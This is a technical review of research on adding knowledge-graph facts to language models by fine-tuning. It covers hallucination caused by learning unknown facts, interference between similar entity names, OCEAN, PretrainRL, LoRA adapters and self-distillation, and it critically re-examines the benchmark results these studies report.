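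### New facts in fine-tuning data

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) turned Wikidata triples into questions and sorted them by how well PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could already answer them. They asked each question with ten sets of worked examples, each time recording the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. A fact was "highly known" if the most likely answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, "weakly known" if only the sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if every answer was wrong.

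They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions at a time, varied the share of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other entities. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy was lower the more of them there were. A simple formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

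$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the training set. The formula predicts 44.2% accuracy after learning a set of only known facts and 28.6% after learning a set of only unknown ones. The results for two of the training sets show where the losses fall:

| Training facts | Passes | All test questions | Highly known facts | Maybe known facts |
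|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe known | 5–10 | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| Maybe known | 50 | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| Unknown | 5–10 | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% |
| Unknown | 50 | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known facts wrong, although it had answered them consistently before training.

Leaving out the unknown facts prevented most of the harm, but that defeats the purpose of adding a graph's facts to a model. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on attempted questions stayed at 61.8% however long training lasted. But after 50 passes the model attempted only 55.6% of questions, so it answered 34% of all questions correctly, compared with 38.8% without the replacement.

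The harm extended to relations absent from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. They tested only one model, and they note that their measure does not separate facts the model has lost from facts it still stores but fails to produce.

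### Interference between similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

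They then invented places to test whether a habit of guessing explains the harm. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no prior knowledge of either kind and learned both completely, so a guessing habit should have caused similar harm in both cases. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with realistic names but by only about 4 with codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, names that mixed real syllables with code fragments caused intermediate drops in accuracy.

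Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which a fact links a vector $k$ for its subject to a vector $u$ for its answer. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an existing subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. Only the last factor depends on the existing subject, and it measures how similar the two subjects are.

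Suppose Milan's vector is (1, 0), Bergadena's is (0.8, 0.6), and the code's is (0.1, 0.995). Training that raises the score of "Greece" by 1 for Bergadena also raises it by 0.8 for Milan, while the same increase for the code raises it by only 0.1 for Milan. If "Italy" scored 0.5 higher than "Greece" for Milan before training and its score did not change, the model would place Milan in Greece after training on Bergadena, but not after training on the code.

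Most graph entities have ordinary names, so adding them carries this risk. But the invented places involved only one relation, so a guessing habit may still contribute to the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found across relations. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that interference may disrupt recall without erasing the facts.

### Models trained only on a graph

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models from scratch only on triples from Google's knowledge graph, so the researchers knew exactly which facts each model had been trained on. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and the smallest dataset had about 6.5 million triples. Given a head and a relation, a model had to supply the tail. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the tails listed for that pair.

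Larger models and longer training both reduced hallucination on facts in the training data. But getting close to the lowest rate for a given model size took 20 or more passes, because each fact appears only once in the graph, whereas ordinary text repeats many facts. Even on the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained model hallucinated about 5% of the time on facts it had seen, or 1.5% when it always gave its most likely answer. Adding facts raised the rate for a given model size and number of passes.

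On triples outside the training data, every model hallucinated at least half the time, and the extra passes eventually raised this rate. Many of these facts, such as the tracks on an album, cannot be inferred from others. When the models always gave the most likely answer, the hallucination rate rose more steeply, and they named fewer of the correct tails for relations with several, such as a paper's authors.

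These models had no earlier knowledge to lose, so the experiment does not measure forgetting. It does suggest that a model needs many passes to learn facts that appear only once in the data, and Gekhman and colleagues found that long training on new facts does the most harm.

The remaining errors probably don't come from a lack of space in the weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites an estimate that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.6 billion parameters could hold 3.2 billion bits. Picking one city out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Even at 100 bits per triple, the smallest dataset would fill only a fifth of the space. The 3-million-parameter model, however, was too small for the data because it could hold only about 630,000 facts of 10 bits each.

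### OCEAN: a small graph model as judge

*OCEAN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model to imitate paths in the graph, then uses that model's probabilities to determine how strongly training acts on the entities in a larger model's reasoning. This avoids training a model on the graph's answers. The method uses no preference pairs, and "alignment" in the paper means making the reasoning resemble graph paths.

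To train the small model, a program samples paths from Wikidata5M, a graph drawn from Wikidata. GPT-4 writes each path out as a chain of reasoning, composes questions whose answer is the last entity, and tries to answer them from the text. The share it gets right becomes the path's weight in training. The small model is GPT2-Medium, which dates from 2019 and has about 355 million parameters, and it learns from 6,000 of these questions. The larger model then writes its own reasoning for questions from CWQ, without seeing the reference answers, and trains to maximise

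$$\hat V = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|c_t|}\sum_{e\in c_t} w(e)\,\log \pi_0(e\mid s_t)\right], \qquad w(e) = \frac{\pi_\theta(e\mid s_t)}{\lambda(e\mid s_t)}$$

$$\lambda = \begin{cases}\mu_\phi & \text{if } e \text{ is part of an entity}\\ \pi_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the reasoning texts, and $T$ is the number of steps in a text. $c_t$ is the text of step $t$, $e$ is one of its tokens, and $s_t$ is the question plus the earlier steps. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is its original version, and $\mu_\phi$ is the small graph model.

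The reward for each token is its log-probability under the original model, which is never positive. The weight $w(e)$ sets how much that token counts. Suppose the next token is Marie Curie's birthplace. The original model gives "Warsaw" 0.49 and "Paris" 0.30, while the graph model gives them 0.80 and 0.10. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$:

| Token in the text | Weight | Log-probability | Contribution |
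|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.49 / 0.80 = 0.61 | −0.71 | −0.44 |
| Paris | 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.00 | −1.20 | −3.61 |

Training can raise the total most by making "Paris" less likely, which makes "Warsaw" more likely because probabilities add up to one. If the denominator held the original model's probabilities, both weights would be 1 and the contributions would be −0.71 and −1.20, a much smaller difference. The formula does use the original model's probabilities there for words that are not entities, so the graph model has no influence on those words, and training favours wording to which the original model already gives a high probability. Wu and colleagues intend this to keep the model's writing stable.

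The method depends on how accurate the graph model's probabilities are. If GPT2-Medium gives a correct but obscure name a probability of 0.001, the name gets a very large weight, and training strongly discourages the name. Wu and colleagues prove that $\hat V$ is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average, but the proof assumes that the graph model generated the entity tokens. The larger model generated them in the experiments, so the proof does not cover those results.

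A higher $\hat V$ is therefore not evidence of more accurate answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, OCEAN raised Mistral's $\hat V$ from −19.08 to −3.12, but its accuracy when answering without the articles fell from 28.13% to 27.54%.

### OCEAN compared with SFT

Wu and colleagues compared OCEAN with SFT on CWQ questions and their short reference answers. The table shows scores on ARC's school science questions and an average over five common-sense tests:

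| Model | ARC: before | ARC: SFT | ARC: OCEAN | Common sense: before | Common sense: SFT | Common sense: OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 79.93 | 61.87 | 80.60 | 61.56 | 51.04 | 61.48 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 65.89 | 18.06 | 63.21 | 57.10 | 30.58 | 62.22 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.29 | 65.22 | 87.63 | 65.73 | 64.66 | 65.44 |
| Mistral-0.2 7B | 73.91 | 43.48 | 68.90 | 60.98 | 31.05 | 61.82 |

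SFT lowered ARC scores by an average of 29.6 points, and OCEAN lowered them by an average of 1.7. The ARC percentages are all consistent with a test of 299 questions, the size of the validation set for ARC's harder part. If the test had 299 questions, Llama's gain of 0.67 points with OCEAN would be two questions, and Mistral's loss of 5.01 points would be 15. On HotpotQA without the articles, OCEAN changed no model's accuracy by much more than a point. OCEAN therefore does far less harm than this form of SFT, but there is little evidence that it improves recall of facts.

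The comparison also puts SFT at a disadvantage. SFT used CWQ's question–answer pairs, about half of which failed Zhang and colleagues' audit, while OCEAN never used the answers. SFT also taught the models to answer without reasoning. No model in the study was trained on its own reasoning without the graph model, so the study doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

### Format failure mistaken for forgetting

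Wu and colleagues attribute the losses under SFT to forgetting and to conflicts between graph facts and the models' existing knowledge. Gemma's score of 18.06% on ARC is too low for that explanation alone. Picking one of four options at random for every question would score about 25% on average, and with 299 questions it would score as low as Gemma did only about three times in a thousand. On OpenBookQA, another science test with four options, Gemma fell from 51.80% to 7.40%.

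More likely, many of Gemma's answers were no longer in a form the scorer accepted. SFT had taught it to reply with short names, and the scorer required an exact match. If $r$ is the share of answers in an acceptable form and $a$ is the accuracy of those answers, the score is $r \times a$. Gemma would score 18.06% if it had kept its original accuracy of 65.89% but only 27% of its answers were acceptable. It would get the same score if it were guessing and 72% were acceptable. Both cases involve a format failure, but Gemma would have lost much more knowledge in the second.

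Gemma's other results support this interpretation. SFT improved its scores on HotpotQA with the articles supplied, from 26.33% to 29.75%, and on MuSiQue, a similar test, from 5.84% to 12.53%. The answers to both tests are short phrases, like those in the SFT data. When Gemma had to answer from memory, without the articles, its HotpotQA score fell by 2.67 points. That drop is probably a better measure of how much knowledge it lost than the 48-point fall on ARC.

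Format does not clearly explain every loss. Llama's score on HotpotQA with the articles supplied fell from 32.78% to 8.22%, although the test expects short answers. Forgotten facts are also an unlikely cause of this drop, because the articles contain the information needed.

Researchers could separate format failure from a loss of recall by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the four options before and after SFT. If Warsaw is option B in a question about Curie's birthplace, a model that writes "Warsaw, Poland" may be marked wrong for not writing "B". This test counts the model as correct if it gives "Warsaw" a higher probability per token than the other options. If accuracy measured this way hardly changes, the original drop in accuracy came from format. If it falls to 25%, the level of chance, the model can no longer recall the answers, although hints or probes might still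 find them.

Another check is to retrain the model briefly on the answer format, using questions about unrelated subjects. If its science scores recover, the science facts were still there. The same checks would help with KARMA's SFT comparison, where one score also fell below chance.

### PretrainRL: preference pairs during continued pretraining

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should correct facts before a model learns how to behave, because later training makes its knowledge more rigid. The method continues training models that have already finished pretraining, using DPO on facts from Wikidata.

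They blame many hallucinations on common facts crowding out rare ones. A model that has read about many people born in Paris may come to associate "born in" with "Paris" and pay too little attention to whose birthplace the question asks for. To find such habits, the researchers have the model answer a sample of questions about each relation and collect its 20 most common answers. For each fact, they pair the correct answer with five wrong ones drawn from that list. The loss is

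$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DPO} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{CT}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CT}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the question and its correct answer. Like the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues add to DPO, it discourages training from lowering the probability of the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on PopQA:

| Model | Before | DPO only | Next-token loss only | PretrainRL |
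|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05% | 9.67% | 29.97% | 37.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32% | 13.08% | 38.53% | 48.61% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.66% | 15.68% | 13.40% | 50.16% |

DPO alone made all three models worse. For Qwen3-4B, it also cut the share of questions with a correct answer among the top 50 candidates from 31.60% to 18.06%. Lowering the probability of popular wrong answers evidently did not make the correct ones more likely.

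The researchers trained and tested the models on the same questions, so the gains show memorisation. They also measured side effects on Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Before | PretrainRL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.39 | 52.01 | 31.76 |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 50.81 | 49.06 | 29.38 |
| GSM8K | 83.62 | 80.97 | 0.53 |
| MATH | 14.46 | 17.22 | 0.26 |
| BBH | 71.80 | 66.07 | 4.02 |

Liu and colleagues report no noticeable overall decline with PretrainRL, but a fall of almost six points on BBH is not trivial. The SFT model's score of 0.53% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, looks like another format failure. These problems require few facts about the world, and a model trained to reply with a short name may stop working through them.

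Liu and colleagues did not test how training affected known facts about similar entities. Before training, the right answer was missing from Qwen3-4B's top 50 for about two-thirds of the PopQA questions, so many of the facts were probably new to it. Gekhman and colleagues found harm under those conditions. Liu and colleagues' evidence for training early is also weak, because PretrainRL raised the accuracy of the pretrained Qwen3-4B by 24.6 points and that of its instruction-tuned version by 22.5.

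### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $W_0$ stays frozen and training changes only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. One of the larger matrices in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or 58.7 million weights. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so the adapter adds only 18,432 weights. Removing it restores the original model exactly.

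While the adapter is in place, however, the product $BA$ can change every entry of the matrix, even if the adapter is small. At rank 1, it alters the matrix's output for every input that has a nonzero dot product with $A$, whether or not that input concerns the new facts.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used rank-1 adapters to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts from DBpedia. The adapters learned nearly all of them. The researchers then tested the model on all 21,036 questions in their collection and counted how many had moved to a better or worse category of knowledge:

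| New facts | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| 3,000 | 22.2% | 23.5% |

Training on ten facts did slightly more harm than training on 3,000. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the time, but after learning ten facts it never did. It also gave less than half as many different answers, and one answer, the French town of Alençon, appeared 9,393 times. A model that answers "Alençon" to unrelated questions may still store many of the right answers. But repeated answers of this kind explained only 29% of the cases in which a highly known fact became unknown.

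Mixing known facts into the training data sometimes reduced the harm to other knowledge. With one known fact for each of the 3,000 new ones, the share of questions whose answers got worse fell from 23.5% to 20.2%. With ten known facts per new one, it fell to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts. Scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU tended to drop after adapter training.

### Limiting changes to the model's outputs

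Kaplan and colleagues compared LoRA with other ways to limit the damage, again using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

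Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, taught the model how to answer but almost no new facts. This approach suits developers who plan to leave the facts in the graph and look them up.

Self-distillation was the only method that both taught the new facts and preserved most of the old ones. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the answer format, then froze a copy. Next, they trained the model on all the facts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. The penalty was just as effective when it covered only the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but had no effect when it covered 76 random ones. This suggests that the penalty works by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers.

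Self-distillation's advantage was smaller on more typical training data. After SFT on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on known facts fell from a peak of 86.9% to 79.5%, while self-distillation ended at 85.2%. The test had only 229 questions, so the final difference is about 13 answers.
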